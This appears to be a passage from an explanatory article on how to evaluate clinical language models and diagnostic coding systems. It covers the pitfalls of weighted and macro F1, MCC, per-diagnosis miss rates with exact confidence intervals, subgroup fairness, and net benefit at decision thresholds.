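Weighted F1 scores each diagnosis separately, as macro F1 does, but gives common diagnoses more weight, as micro F1 does. *PsychiatryBench* (2025), a test of language models on psychiatric tasks, reports it beside exact-match accuracy and describes it as giving a more flexible and balanced view. The balance is between precision and recall, not between common and rare diagnoses. Neither figure would show that a model always misses one rare disorder.

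Opitz is skeptical of weighted F1. He compares the usual measures on five properties. The first is monotonicity, which means that another correct answer never lowers the score and another error never raises it. The others are whether the score depends on which class an error falls in, whether it is a plain average over classes, whether it stays the same when classes become more or less common, and whether guessing earns a known baseline score. Accuracy has only monotonicity, and weighted F1 has only the dependence on class. He puts weighted F1 right next to accuracy on a scale from micro to macro, and he finds no clear reason to prefer weighted F1.

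His data support this. In a 2017 competition to classify the sentiment of tweets, weighted F1 was within 0.7 points of accuracy for each of the eight systems he tabulates. But he analyzes tasks in which every case has exactly one label, so each mistake is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another, which makes micro F1 equal to accuracy. This doesn't hold for clinical notes, because a system can miss a diagnosis without flagging a wrong one. In multi-label prediction, weighted F1 most resembles micro F1, and a program that always answers "no" scores 0 on both.

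Even so, micro and weighted F1 can differ widely. Pulmonary embolism accounts for 10 of the 800 recorded diagnoses in the example, so its F1 makes up 1.25% of weighted F1. A version of System A that never flagged pulmonary embolism would have a weighted F1 of 0.841, and one that identified it perfectly would have 0.854. A version that flagged it in all 1,000 patients would also have a weighted F1 of 0.841, but its micro F1 would fall to 0.527 because the pooled count includes all 990 false flags. Weighted F1 can therefore hide both a failure to find a rare disease and many false alarms for it, while micro F1 at least reveals the false alarms.

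#### How a correct prediction can lower the score

The lack of monotonicity is easiest to see in a small case. Suppose a system looks for two diagnoses in 11 notes. Ten notes have the first diagnosis, and the system finds all ten with no false flags, so F1 is 1. One note has the second diagnosis. The system finds it but also flags eight other notes by mistake, so F1 is 2/(2 + 8), or 0.2. Weighted F1 is

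(10 × 1 + 1 × 0.2) / 11 = 0.927

Now add a twelfth note that has only the second diagnosis, and suppose the system gets it entirely right. F1 for the second diagnosis rises to 4/(4 + 8), or 0.333. But its support has gone from one to two, so the weaker score now has more weight:

(10 × 1 + 2 × 0.333) / 12 = 0.889

The system made no new mistakes and improved on its weaker diagnosis, yet its weighted F1 fell. If System B correctly handled one more patient who had only a clot, its weighted F1 would also fall, but only slightly, from 0.8451 to 0.8447. Its micro and macro F1 would both rise.

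Opitz proves that an added error can raise weighted F1. When a system makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each diagnosis, one more missed diagnosis can also raise weighted F1, but only if the score is already below 0.5.

This flaw matters less when ranking systems on the same notes, because the weights depend only on the reference labels and are therefore the same for every system. Correcting any of a system's decisions can only raise its score. The flaw matters more when the notes change. A hospital that tracks weighted F1 each month could see it fall because more patients came in with a disease that the system predicts poorly, even if the system got better at detecting that disease.

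Weighted F1 is also hard to interpret. Accuracy estimates the chance that a decision is right, and recall estimates the chance that the system finds a diagnosis that is present. Weighted F1 averages the harmonic mean of precision and recall across diagnoses, weighted by how often each diagnosis appears in the test set, and the result doesn't correspond to the chance of any event.

#### Why a weighted false-negative rate adds nothing

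Some readers may want to avoid F1 and weight the false-negative rate by support instead. But this gives the pooled rate again. For each diagnosis, the false-negative rate is FN/s, and multiplying it by s leaves FN:

Σ(s × FN/s) / Σs = ΣFN / Σs

The right-hand side is all missed diagnoses divided by all recorded diagnoses. By the same algebra, support-weighted recall always equals micro recall, so a paper that lists both is reporting the same number twice. Both versions of the false-negative rate are 126/800, or 15.75%, for System A and 118/800, or 14.75%, for System B. The weighted rate can also hide large differences on individual diagnoses. The false-negative rate for pulmonary embolism is 90% for System A and 10% for System B, but the weighted rate differs by only one percentage point.

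The support weights don't cancel for precision, because its denominator is the number of flags. System B's support-weighted precision is 84.4%, but its pooled precision is 81.3%.

#### When weighting by support is reasonable

Weighting by support makes sense if a diagnosis's frequency reflects its importance fairly well. In billing, ten times as many cases of a disease mean roughly ten times as much coding work, and a department could reasonably want a score that reflects its usual workload. The test notes then need about the same mix of diagnoses as the notes the system will read in use. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) accepts a weighted average if the study reports the support weights, and adds that readers still need class-by-class results to locate the errors. With both, a reader can also compute macro F1 or apply different weights.

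Even for billing, micro F1 seems the better choice to measure workload, since a wrong code takes a coder the same time to delete whether the disease is rare or common. Weighted F1 is a poor choice whenever the concern is missing rare, dangerous diagnoses, because it gives them the least weight even though missing them may do the most harm.

### Two formulas called macro F1

Researchers use the name "macro F1" for two calculations. The first, which this section has used so far, computes F1 for each diagnosis and then averages the scores. The second averages precision and recall over the diagnoses and then takes the harmonic mean of those averages. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) defines macro F1 in the second way, while the *f1_score* function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, computes the first.

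System A's average precision is 72.5% and its average recall is 62.5%, so the second formula gives 0.671 instead of 0.642. For System B, it gives 0.725 instead of 0.676. A reader who compared System A's 0.671 from one paper with System B's 0.676 from another would think the two systems were nearly equal.

Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, proved that calculating macro F1 from average precision and average recall never gives a lower score than averaging the per-class F1 scores, and that the gap can approach 0.5. The gap grows when a system has high precision and low recall on some classes and the opposite on others. Suppose two diagnoses each occur in 100 of 1,000 notes. The system flags the first in only ten notes, all correctly, so it has 100% precision and 10% recall. It flags the second in every note, so it has 10% precision and 100% recall. Each diagnosis has an F1 of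 0.18, so averaging the F1 scores gives 0.18. But average precision and average recall are both 55%, so the other method gives 0.55 to a system that is bad at both diagnoses.

Their proofs concern tasks with one label per case, but the inequality depends only on the precisions and recalls, so it also holds for multi-label prediction. The gap is smaller in ordinary use. In simulations with classifiers of varying quality, Opitz and Burst found differences of up to about two percentage points, which could still decide a close competition. They recommend the first formula because people usually choose macro F1 to give rare and common classes equal weight. They also ask researchers at least to state which formula they used. Opitz found that only 23.8% of the 42 competition papers printed a formula, and he cites a team in 2023 that learned too late that the competition's organizers were using the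 second formula.

When there is only one diagnosis, Collot and colleagues use "macro F1" in a third sense, to mean the average of the F1 for "yes" answers and the F1 for "no" answers. On pulmonary embolism, a program that always answers "no" would get about 0.50 by this method, though its ordinary F1 is 0.

### Averaging by note

All these averages run over diagnoses. One can also compute F1 for each note and average over the notes, which scikit-learn calls the "samples" average. For one note, F1 is twice the number of correctly flagged diagnoses, divided by the number recorded plus the number flagged. If a patient has hypertension, diabetes and heart failure and the system flags the first two, the note scores 4/5, or 0.80. Its overlap score was 0.67. The two scores always rank individual notes in the same order, but F1 gives partly right answers a higher score.

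Averaging F1 by note gives every patient equal weight, however many codes they have. It suits readers who want to know how good the code list is for a typical patient. Like overlap accuracy, it is of little use for finding diseases the system often misses, because a note with 12 codes still scores 0.96 if the system misses only the pulmonary embolism. As with exact-match accuracy, readers can't calculate it from a table of per-diagnosis counts.

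If a note has no recorded diagnosis and the system rightly flags nothing, its F1 is 0/0, which scikit-learn counts as 0 by default. In the running example, 800 diagnoses are spread over 1,000 notes, so at least 200 notes have none of the four, and a perfect system could score no more than 0.80 under the default.

### Diagnoses with no test cases

The same 0/0 problem affects macro F1 when a diagnosis on the list never occurs in the test notes and the system never predicts it. scikit-learn again sets that diagnosis's F1 to 0 by default, with a warning, but the user can choose 1 or leave the diagnosis out of the average.

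Suppose the list in the example had a fifth diagnosis that no patient has and that System A never flags. For the same predictions, System A's macro F1 would be 0.513 if the fifth diagnosis counts as 0, 0.713 if it counts as 1, and 0.642 if it is left out.

Leaving out undefined scores can make macro F1 sensitive to a single false flag. If System A flagged the fifth diagnosis in just one of the 1,000 notes, its F1 for that diagnosis would change from undefined to 0, and macro F1 would drop from 0.642 to 0.513. Two systems tested on the same notes could also have their scores averaged over different sets of diagnoses. It is safer to fix the list of diagnoses before scoring, using only the reference labels, and to report how many are on it. False flags for the excluded diagnoses then need a separate count.

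When the list of codes is long, leaving some out of the average instead of counting them as 0 can change macro F1 by more than the real differences between systems. The MERLIN-DDx study of admission notes averaged over 830 of its 1,157 codes. Counting the other 327 as 0 would cut every macro F1 by more than a quarter, for example from 10.4 to about 7.5.

Micro F1 does not have this problem, because it pools false positives for an absent diagnosis with those for every other diagnosis. Weighted F1 also avoids it, but in a worse way, by giving zero weight to any diagnosis with no test cases. A system could flag such a diagnosis in every note without affecting its score.

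Macro scores can also depend on the convention for undefined precision. In the part of the 2008 competition that relied on inference, one entry by Savova and colleagues never correctly predicted "questionable". Their table lists the precision for that judgment as 0, but their reported macro precision of 0.963 is possible only if that precision was counted as 1. Their macro F1 of 0.620 was not affected, because it is the average of the separate F1 scores, with 0 for "questionable". The second macro formula would have given 0.749 for the same results.

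### True negatives and the Matthews correlation coefficient

The main objection to every version of F1 is that it ignores true negatives, which sometimes matter. The hypertension example has 450 true positives, 50 false negatives and 50 false positives, which gives an F1 of 0.90. It also has 450 true negatives, so the system correctly clears 90% of the patients who don't have hypertension. With no true negatives and the same other counts, the system would have wrongly flagged every patient without hypertension, and F1 would still be 0.90. Collot and colleagues make this objection about automated judges, which can do badly on the negative cases and still have a high F1.

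Chicco and Jurman want researchers to replace both F1 and accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between the predictions and the reference labels, with both written as 0s and 1s. It runs from −1 to 1, and predictions made by tossing a coin score 0 on average. For hypertension, MCC is 0.80 in the example and −0.10 in the version with no true negatives, while F1 is the same in both. *TRIAGE* (2026), a review of how to report on medical AI, points out that MCC also stays the same if "yes" and "no" are swapped.

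This is a real advantage for common diagnoses, but it mostly disappears for rare ones. When true negatives far outnumber the other outcomes, they cancel out of the formula, and MCC comes close to the square root of precision times recall. For pulmonary embolism, System A has an MCC of 0.220 and System B has 0.396, while the square roots are 0.224 and 0.407. So on a list of a thousand mostly rare codes, MCC is in effect another average of precision and recall, and it will often lead to much the same conclusions as F1.

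MCC is undefined when a system never flags a diagnosis, which is common with rare codes. Chicco and Jurman argue for counting such cases as 0, and they concede that MCC can fluctuate widely in extreme cases. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (2024) notes that MCC depends on prevalence, which makes results from different datasets hard to compare. F1 has the same weakness. Opitz shows that multiclass MCC isn't monotonic. In one of his examples, adding ten errors raises it from 0.00 to 0.07.

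*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) objects that MCC rewards arbitrary behavior, and it recommends adding up the expected cost of errors instead. For one diagnosis, MCC equals Youden's J (recall minus the false-positive rate) multiplied by a factor that grows as the system's answers become more lopsided. System A flags only two patients in 1,000, so its J of 0.10 more than doubles. System B flags 49, so its J of 0.86 shrinks by more than half. "Arbitrary" seems too strong for clinical alerts, because J takes no account of precision and this factor brings it into MCC, giving a system some credit for raising few false alarms. But the size of that credit doesn't depend on the consequences of a false alarm or a missed clot.

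MCC also requires a choice of average. Like F1, it is calculated separately for each diagnosis, so a system with 1,157 codes has 1,157 MCC values. A plain average over the four diagnoses in the example gives System A 0.610 and System B 0.654, which ranks them in the same order as macro F1. Weighting by support would again give pulmonary embolism only 1.25% of the total weight.

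## The case for reporting error rates diagnosis by diagnosis

Researchers who study medical tests rarely average over diseases. The mean sensitivity of a hospital's pregnancy test and its HIV test would not help a doctor, who needs to know how good the test she is ordering is. On this view, a system that predicts 1,157 diagnoses amounts to 1,157 tests that share the same software, and each needs its own recall, specificity and predictive values.

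Precision is also called the positive predictive value. The negative predictive value, TN / (TN + FN), is the share of unflagged notes whose patients don't have the disease. Like accuracy, it can be high for a rare disease without meaning much. System A in the running example misses nine of ten pulmonary embolisms, yet its negative predictive value is 989/998, or 99.1%, compared with 99.0% for a program that never flags the condition.

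The main argument for separate figures for each diagnosis is that performance varies so much between them. In *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) tested 46 language models on whether they could identify 29 conditions in 380 notes from two American hospitals. The models are now old (the newest from Anthropic was Claude 3.5 Sonnet). For hypertension, the Claude models had an average F1 of 93.3%, and Meta's open Llama models had 76.7%. For drug abuse, the averages were 77.0% and 11.6%.

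An F1 score doesn't show whether a model misses drug abuse or flags it too often. *Etiologic classification of suspected MINOCA using cardiovascular magnetic resonance reports* gives sensitivity and specificity for each diagnosis instead. It compares a language model with three human readers on written reports of heart scans from patients who seemed to have had a heart attack without a blocked artery. The model found 85.4% of cases of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle), more than any of the human readers. But it found only 44.4% of cases of Takotsubo syndrome, a sudden weakening of the heart that often follows stress, while the best human reader found 88.9%. The model's specificity for Takotsubo was 100%, so all its errors on that diagnosis were misses. With separate rates, a hospital might reasonably decide to trust this model on myocarditis and ignore it on Takotsubo, which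 it could not do from an average.

### The miss rate and the figures it needs beside it

The false-negative rate is 100% minus recall, but it makes differences between high-recall systems easier to see. Recalls of 98% and 96% look similar, but the false-negative rates are 2% and 4%, so the second system misses twice as many patients. For diseases that can kill quickly if untreated, the false-negative rate is worth reporting in its own column.

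A low miss rate means little alone, because a system can bring it to zero by flagging everyone. Qwen 1.5 0.5B, a tiny model that Mukherjee and colleagues tested, did almost exactly this. Its recall over the 29 conditions was 100.0%, and its precision was 15.1%. The conditions were present in 1,666 of the 11,020 pairs of note and condition, which is also 15.1%, so the model must have answered "yes" nearly every time.

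More useful systems also accept extra false alarms to miss fewer cases, but to a less extreme degree. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) describes a system for diagnosing appendicitis in children, in which a language model extracts clinical features and a conventional classifier makes the prediction. On patients from an outside hospital, the system missed 15 cases, while the same language model missed 57 when it made the diagnosis itself. The system's false-negative rate was 6.5%, but its specificity was 39.4%, so it flagged about 61% of the children who did not have appendicitis. That many false alarms might be acceptable for deciding who needs an ultrasound scan, but not for deciding who needs surgery.

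Evaluations that report the false-negative rate should also report the false-positive rate or precision, and preferably both, because those two can give very different impressions of a system when a disease is rare.

### How many cases a miss rate needs

System B misses one of ten pulmonary embolisms, so its false-negative rate is 10%. With so few cases, the true rate could be very different. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 44.5%.

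The limits come from asking which true miss rates fit the result. If the true rate were 0.3%, there would be only about a 2.5% chance of missing even one case in ten. If it were 44.5%, there would be only a 2.5% chance of missing as few as one. For a true miss rate m, the upper limit solves

(1 − m)¹⁰ + 10m(1 − m)⁹ = 0.025

The textbook shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors would give a range of −8.6% to 28.6%. A miss rate can't be negative, and the upper limit is far too low.

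A perfect score on a few cases is also weak evidence. The Claude and GPT models in the study by Mukherjee and colleagues agreed with the reference labels on all 12 patients with HIV, for an F1 of 100%. With only 12 cases, the exact interval for the miss rate still reaches 26.5%.

How many cases are enough depends on the claim. Suppose a developer wants to show that a system misses fewer than 5% of pulmonary embolisms. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of finding all of n cases would be 0.95 to the power of n, which falls below 5% at n = 59. So the developer needs about 60 cases without a single miss. At a prevalence of 1%, that means about 6,000 notes. (This is a one-sided limit. Getting the upper end of an ordinary two-sided 95% interval below 5% takes 72 cases, or 7,200 notes.)

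Sixty cases is also a minimum, because it assumes the system misses none. A system with a true miss rate of 2% would have a 30% chance of missing none of 60 cases. If it misses one, the developer needs 93 cases in total to make the same claim.

Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, approach the problem through the width of the interval. They suggest that a 95% interval should generally be no wider than 0.1, or 10 percentage points. For recall, the number of notes required is approximately

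N = recall × (1 − recall) / (SE² × prevalence)

where SE, the standard error, is the desired width divided by 3.92. If the expected recall is 90% and the prevalence is 1%, N is about 13,800. Measuring a specificity of 96% to the same width takes only about 60 notes, because nearly every patient counts toward it. Recall is what makes testing on rare diseases expensive.

Random sampling is impractical for very rare diseases. If a disease appears in one note in 10,000, researchers would need about 600,000 notes to find 60 cases. The whole of MIMIC-IV has 331,794 discharge summaries, according to Jones, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Imbalance Effects on Performance and Demographic Fairness of Clinical Language Models*. Researchers can look for extra notes from patients known to have the disease and estimate recall from those. They can't calculate precision directly from that sample,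 because the disease is more common in it than in clinical notes as a whole.

Ten cases can still be enough to tell very different systems apart. In the same ten patients, System B finds nine of the clots and System A finds one. If the two were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance at most about 2% of the time. This is decent evidence that System B misses fewer clots, although its own miss rate remains very uncertain.

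### When one patient has several notes

These calculations treat each case as independent evidence, but notes from the same patient aren't independent. Doctors often copy text from one note to the next, so a system that misses a disease in one note will probably miss it in the others. If the 60 notes without a miss came from 20 patients, and the system always got either all of a patient's notes right or all of them wrong, the notes would count as only 20 cases. The upper limit on the miss rate would then be about 14% instead of 5%.

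The usual remedy is to bootstrap by patient. The researcher randomly draws as many patients as the test set contains, allowing repeats, and keeps all the notes of each patient drawn. The researcher then calculates the miss rate, repeats the procedure many times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), a study of chest X-rays, used 500 such resamples to put intervals on differences in miss rates between patient groups. Mukherjee and colleagues resampled whole notes 2,000 times for their F1 scores, because a model's 29 answers about one note are related. They had only one note per patient, so this was equivalent to resampling patients.

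The bootstrap fails when a system misses nothing, because every resample also has no misses and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. For rare diagnoses, it is safer to keep one note per patient and use the exact interval. Edgcomb, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pediatric Emergency Service Use for Suicide and Self-Harm*, kept only each child's most recent visit, which left one visit for each of 3,828 children.

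Repeat patients cause a different problem when some of their notes are in the training data. In the admission-note study by Frick and colleagues, 390 of the 2,184 test admissions (18%) shared a patient with a training admission. In these admissions, the model found 66.8% of the chronic conditions that also appeared in the patient's training record, compared with 24.7% of those that did not. Frick and colleagues suspect some memorization. Another possible reason is that doctors are more likely to mention a condition in a new note if the hospital has recorded it before. Researchers can avoid the problem by putting all of a patient's notes in either the training set or the test set.

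### A model table

The table below shows how a study could report the running example. The decision thresholds are invented, and the brackets hold exact 95% intervals.

| Diagnosis | Threshold | Support | TP | FN | FP | TN | False-negative rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension (A and B) | 0.50 | 500 | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 10.0% (7.5–13.0) | 10.0% (7.5–13.0) | 90.0% (87.0–92.5) |
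| Diabetes (A and B) | 0.50 | 200 | 160 | 40 | 40 | 760 | 20.0% (14.7–26.2) | 5.0% (3.6–6.7) | 80.0% (73.8–85.3) |
| Heart failure (A and B) | 0.50 | 90 | 63 | 27 | 27 | 883 | 30.0% (20.8–40.6) | 3.0% (2.0–4.3) | 70.0% (59.4–79.2) |
| Pulmonary embolism (A) | 0.50 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 989 | 90.0% (55.5–99.7) | 0.1% (0.0–0.6) | 50.0% (1.3–98.7) |
| Pulmonary embolism (B) | 0.05 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 40 | 950 | 10.0% (0.3–44.5) | 4.0% (2.9–5.5) | 18.4% (8.8–32.0) |

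The hypertension row and System B's pulmonary embolism row both show a false-negative rate of 10.0%, but the interval is 5.5 points wide for hypertension and 44 points wide for pulmonary embolism. Without the intervals, the two results would look equally reliable. Recall and specificity don't need their own columns, because recall is 100% minus the false-negative rate and specificity is 100% minus the false-positive rate.

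The counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives are the most valuable figures to report, since readers can compute almost any other measure from them. *Comparative evaluation of multimodal large language models for diagnostic accuracy*, which tested chatbots on children's heart tracings, reports all four, with intervals for the rates. ChatGPT and Gemini had nearly the same accuracy, 61.0% and 60.2%, but they made different errors. ChatGPT missed 75 of the 144 abnormal tracings and wrongly flagged 28 of the 120 normal ones, while Gemini missed 29 and wrongly flagged 76. A clinic concerned mostly about missed abnormalities would therefore prefer Gemini, while one that already had too many referrals would prefer ChatGPT.

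The table should also show how many patients the notes came from and how many notes the system failed to answer. Mukherjee and colleagues left missing answers out of their main scores, which made little difference for most models. But one older model, Qwen 1 14B, gave no usable answer 65% of the time. Its F1 was 58.7% without the missing answers and 5.4% when they counted as mistakes. A missing answer should count as a miss at least for patients who have the disease, because their doctor gets no warning.

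### What to do with thousands of codes

A table with 1,157 rows is too long for an article, so the full table belongs in a supplement, in a form that other researchers can load and regroup, such as a spreadsheet. The article can show two shorter tables.

One approach is to group the codes by frequency, as Frick and colleagues did with their 830 scored codes. The 153 codes that occurred at least 100 times in the training data accounted for 82.8% of all code occurrences there, and the 328 codes that occurred fewer than ten times accounted for about 2%. For their largest trained model, the average F1 was 40.1 (out of 100) for the common codes, 23.3 for the middle group and 9.6 for the rare ones. Miss rates could be reported the same way. If 300 rare codes have two test cases each, the miss rate for any one code is too imprecise to report, but the 600 cases together give a pooled rate to within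 about four percentage points. The pooled rate shows whether the system is bad at rare diseases in general, but not which ones it misses.

The second table should cover a short list of dangerous diagnoses, such as pulmonary embolism, sepsis and meningitis, with a full row for each. Clinicians should choose the list before anyone sees the results. Otherwise a developer can leave out the diagnoses on which the system failed, perhaps unintentionally. Choosing early also gives the researchers time to collect enough cases of each diagnosis.

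### Ranked shortlists and recall at k

Some systems return a ranked list of likely diagnoses instead of yes-or-no decisions. For these, researchers report recall at k, the share of the correct diagnoses that appear among the first k entries. A reader who looks at only those k entries misses the rest, so the miss rate is 1 minus recall at k.

Nuzumlalı, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Label-Wise Attentive Temporal Convolutional Networks Improve Medical Coding*, report a recall at 5 of 62.1% on the 50 most common MIMIC-III codes, for a model they built in 2019. A coder who read only the top five suggestions would miss about 38% of a typical note's codes. Part of that is unavoidable, because even a perfect system can list only half the codes for a note that has ten. A study should report the highest possible recall beside the result. Nuzumlalı and colleagues also complain that researchers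 use inconsistent values of k, the number of suggestions counted, which makes their results hard to compare.

Frick and colleagues use the measure for a task with one confirmed diagnosis per patient, where it is the share of patients whose diagnosis makes the list. Whether training on worked-out reasoning helped their largest model depended on k. The share of cases with the right diagnosis in first place fell from 50.5% to 36.0%, while the share with it in the top three rose from 70.3% to 76.8%. For a doctor who reads only the first suggestion, the miss rate therefore rose from 49.5% to 64.0%, but for one who reads three, it fell from 29.7% to 23.2%.

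Recall at k measures how often the correct diagnosis appears among a system's top k suggestions. A long enough list would include every diagnosis, so k should match the number of suggestions the software will display. Recall at k also needs a breakdown by diagnosis. A system may suggest pulmonary embolism but rank it below five diagnoses it scores as more likely, and only the recall at k for pulmonary embolism would show how often that happens.

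### Miss rates in different groups of patients

A system can also miss the same disease more often in some patients than in others. *Bias and fairness assessment of a natural language processing opioid misuse classifier* (2021) tested a classifier that detects signs of opioid misuse in clinical notes. Among patients who misused opioids, it missed 32% of Black patients and 17% of White patients. The Black patients it missed also had higher risk scores for death and readmission than the missed White patients. Recalibrating the classifier removed the gap with little change to the other error rates. Zhu, Mitragotri and Tamang (2026), in *A fairness framework for natural language processing in substance use disorders*, write that such checks remain uncommon for the groups with the highest overdose death rates, and that hospitals often don't record race reliably enough to do them.

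Coding systems' error rates differ most between age groups. Shim, Lowet and colleagues (2022), in *An exploratory data analysis*, tested a model on the 50 most common MIMIC-III codes and averaged the miss rate over notes. The average was 46.2% for patients aged 18 to 29 and 34.1% for those over 90, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Patients on Medicare, the US program mainly for people over 65, had the lowest miss rate of any insurance group (37.0%) but also the highest false-positive rate (4.7%). The model may therefore just flag more codes for older patients, which would make it look better at coding their notes if only miss rates were reported.

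Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern in MIMIC-IV. One of their models, GatorTron, had an average recall of 22.9% for patients aged 18 to 29 and 55.6% for those over 90. Its accuracy was higher for the younger group, at 27.5% compared with 3.2%, probably because a short list of codes is easier to get exactly right. The recall gap may also be partly an artifact. The figures look like averages over notes, and if notes with no codes counted as zero recall, they would lower the younger group's average.

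Error rates can differ between groups even when a system ranks patients equally well in each one. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) examined 117 models that read chest X-rays and found no significant racial difference in how well any model ranked images with a finding above images without it. But with the same decision threshold for all patients, the false-positive rate differed significantly by race in 107 of the models at one hospital, with a median gap of 12 percentage points. The study advises hospitals that find such a gap to check the threshold first. It also advises comparing groups within age bands, because most of the differences between insurance groups were no longer significant among patients of similar age.

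The error rates for each group are more informative than the gap between them. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model-Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting* (2025) compares ways of prompting a language model to predict deaths in intensive care. One method cut the difference in miss rates between White patients and others from 8.4 to 2.3 percentage points, mostly by missing more deaths among White patients (30.9% instead of 25.1%). The rate for the others barely changed. Reporting only the gap would make this look like an improvement, though few people would call it one.

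Error rates are harder to compare when groups are small. *P-WIN deployment* reports that an alarm for children in intensive care "exhibited fairness across demographic subgroups". The alarm caught 83% of the emergencies among White patients and 57% among Black patients, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = .07). The interval for Black patients ran from 33% to 81%. This is weak evidence of fairness because the data fit a large gap at least as well as no gap, and the paper should have called the result inconclusive.

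### Chance differences and the problem of ranking

Tables with hundreds of rows also show misleading differences that arise by chance. Suppose a system's true miss rate is 20% for each of 100 rare diagnoses, and the test set has ten cases of each. By chance alone, about 11 diagnoses will show no misses, and about three will show a miss rate of 50% or more. A reader would naturally conclude that the system is excellent at the first group and dangerous on the second, although it is equally good at all of them.

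Significance tests don't solve this if there are many of them. Two equally good systems compared on 29 conditions at the usual 5% level would have up to a 77% chance of differing significantly on at least one, if the tests were independent. *Graph augmented transformers improve chemotherapy toxicity symptom extraction from clinical notes* tested whether a model's scores differed across nine patient characteristics and found two significant results. One was for the number of symptom classes a patient had, but no two categories differed significantly when the researchers compared them in pairs.

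This calls for care about claims, but it is a poor reason to withhold the table. A study can limit its formal claims to its short list of dangerous diagnoses and correct for their number, for example by testing each of ten diagnoses at the 0.5% level. It can report the other rows descriptively, with intervals, and flag any alarming result for checking on new notes.

The other objection, that nobody can rank systems from a long table, is correct, and a developer choosing among 46 models will want an average for the first cut. For a single diagnosis, one way to rank models is to set a maximum miss rate and compare their specificity. In *Practical guide to building machine learning-based clinical prediction models using imbalanced datasets*, Luu, Borisenko and colleagues (2024) required a recall of at least 90% from three models that predict which injured patients will need a tracheostomy (a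 surgical opening in the windpipe). They then chose the model with the highest specificity, 85.2%. Because few of the patients (1.7%) had the operation, even this model had a precision of only 9.6%.

When systems predict several diagnoses, a hospital can set a maximum miss rate for each dangerous one, discard the systems that exceed any of these limits and rank the rest by an average. System A would fail any sensible limit for pulmonary embolism. The right limit depends on how much of a burden false flags are. The table shows that System B raises about five more false flags than System A for each extra clot it finds, but the hospital still has to decide whether finding the clot justifies them.

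## The case for judging a system by the decisions it supports

What doctors do when they see a flag determines whether catching one more pulmonary embolism justifies about five extra false flags. The extra flags seem acceptable if doctors respond with a quick blood test, but they may do too much harm if doctors start blood-thinning drugs straight away, because those drugs can cause serious bleeding.

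Many statisticians who work on medical prediction want the score itself to include this trade-off. Van Calster and colleagues make the fullest recent case in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025). They put 32 measures through two tests. The first is whether the measure is "proper", meaning that, on average, no system can score better than one that gives the correct probabilities. The second is whether it either describes statistical performance alone or explicitly weighs the harms of different errors. Seventeen measures pass both tests, 14 pass one, and only F1 fails both. F1 fails the second because it leaves out true negatives, which is a judgment about which outcomes matter that isn't based on the actual harm of an error.

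Van Calster and colleagues recommend that every study report four things:

- **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the system gives a random patient with the disease a higher probability than a random patient without it. Van Aken and colleagues scored their admission-note model this way.
- **A calibration plot**, which compares predicted probabilities with how often the disease actually occurred.
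- **Net benefit**, shown over a range of decision thresholds.
- **A plot of the predicted probabilities**, drawn separately for patients with and without the disease.

They advise against accuracy, balanced accuracy, F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient. They accept recall and specificity as descriptive extras if a study reports both, and the same goes for precision and negative predictive value. So they would allow a table of error rates for each diagnosis, but only in addition to the four items.

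### How a threshold sets the price of a false alarm

Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to order a scan for pulmonary embolism. Let b be the benefit of scanning a patient who has a clot, compared with not scanning, and let h be the harm of scanning a patient who doesn't. If the probability of a clot is p, the scan is worthwhile when

p × b > (1 − p) × h

The two sides are equal at one probability, the decision threshold t, where

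h / b = t / (1 − t)

A doctor who would order a scan for a blood clot at a risk of 10% but no lower treats a needless scan as one-ninth as bad as a missed clot. She accepts up to nine false alarms for each clot found. At a threshold of 50%, a common default in software, she would accept only one. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026), for example, uses a threshold of 0.5 for F1 and recall when it tests models without further training.

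Acting on a system's flags produces a total gain of TP × b − FP × h, compared with acting on nobody. Dividing by b and by the number of patients N gives

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

The formula accounts for missed cases and true negatives through b and h, although it has no separate terms for them. The benefit b is the difference between catching a clot and missing it, and h is the difference between a false alarm and correctly leaving the patient alone. Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient, so a net benefit of 0.005 is worth as much as finding five cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms.

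A system also has to beat two strategies that need no software: flagging nobody, which has a net benefit of zero, and flagging everybody, which can have a high net benefit when the disease is common and false alarms do little harm.

Assel and Vickers (2025) argue in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* that doctors can usually name the risk at which they would act, and that a doctor who can't would have no use for a predicted risk. Their argument seems right for a decision like a biopsy, where doctors already weigh risks this way, but it is less convincing for diagnoses that lead to no particular treatment.

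### Choosing between the two systems

The table gives the net benefit of each strategy for pulmonary embolism, per 1,000 patients.

| Threshold | False alarms accepted per clot found | System A | System B | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.99 | 8.60 | 0.0 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.95 | 6.89 | −42.1 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.89 | 4.56 | −100.0 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.75 | −1.00 | −237.5 |

The two systems are equally useful when finding eight extra clots is worth 39 extra false alarms, which means t/(1 − t) = 8/39, or t = 17.0%. A hospital that accepts five false alarms per extra clot found should choose System B, and one that accepts only four should choose System A. If t is above 18.4%, which is System B's precision, using System B is worse than flagging nobody.

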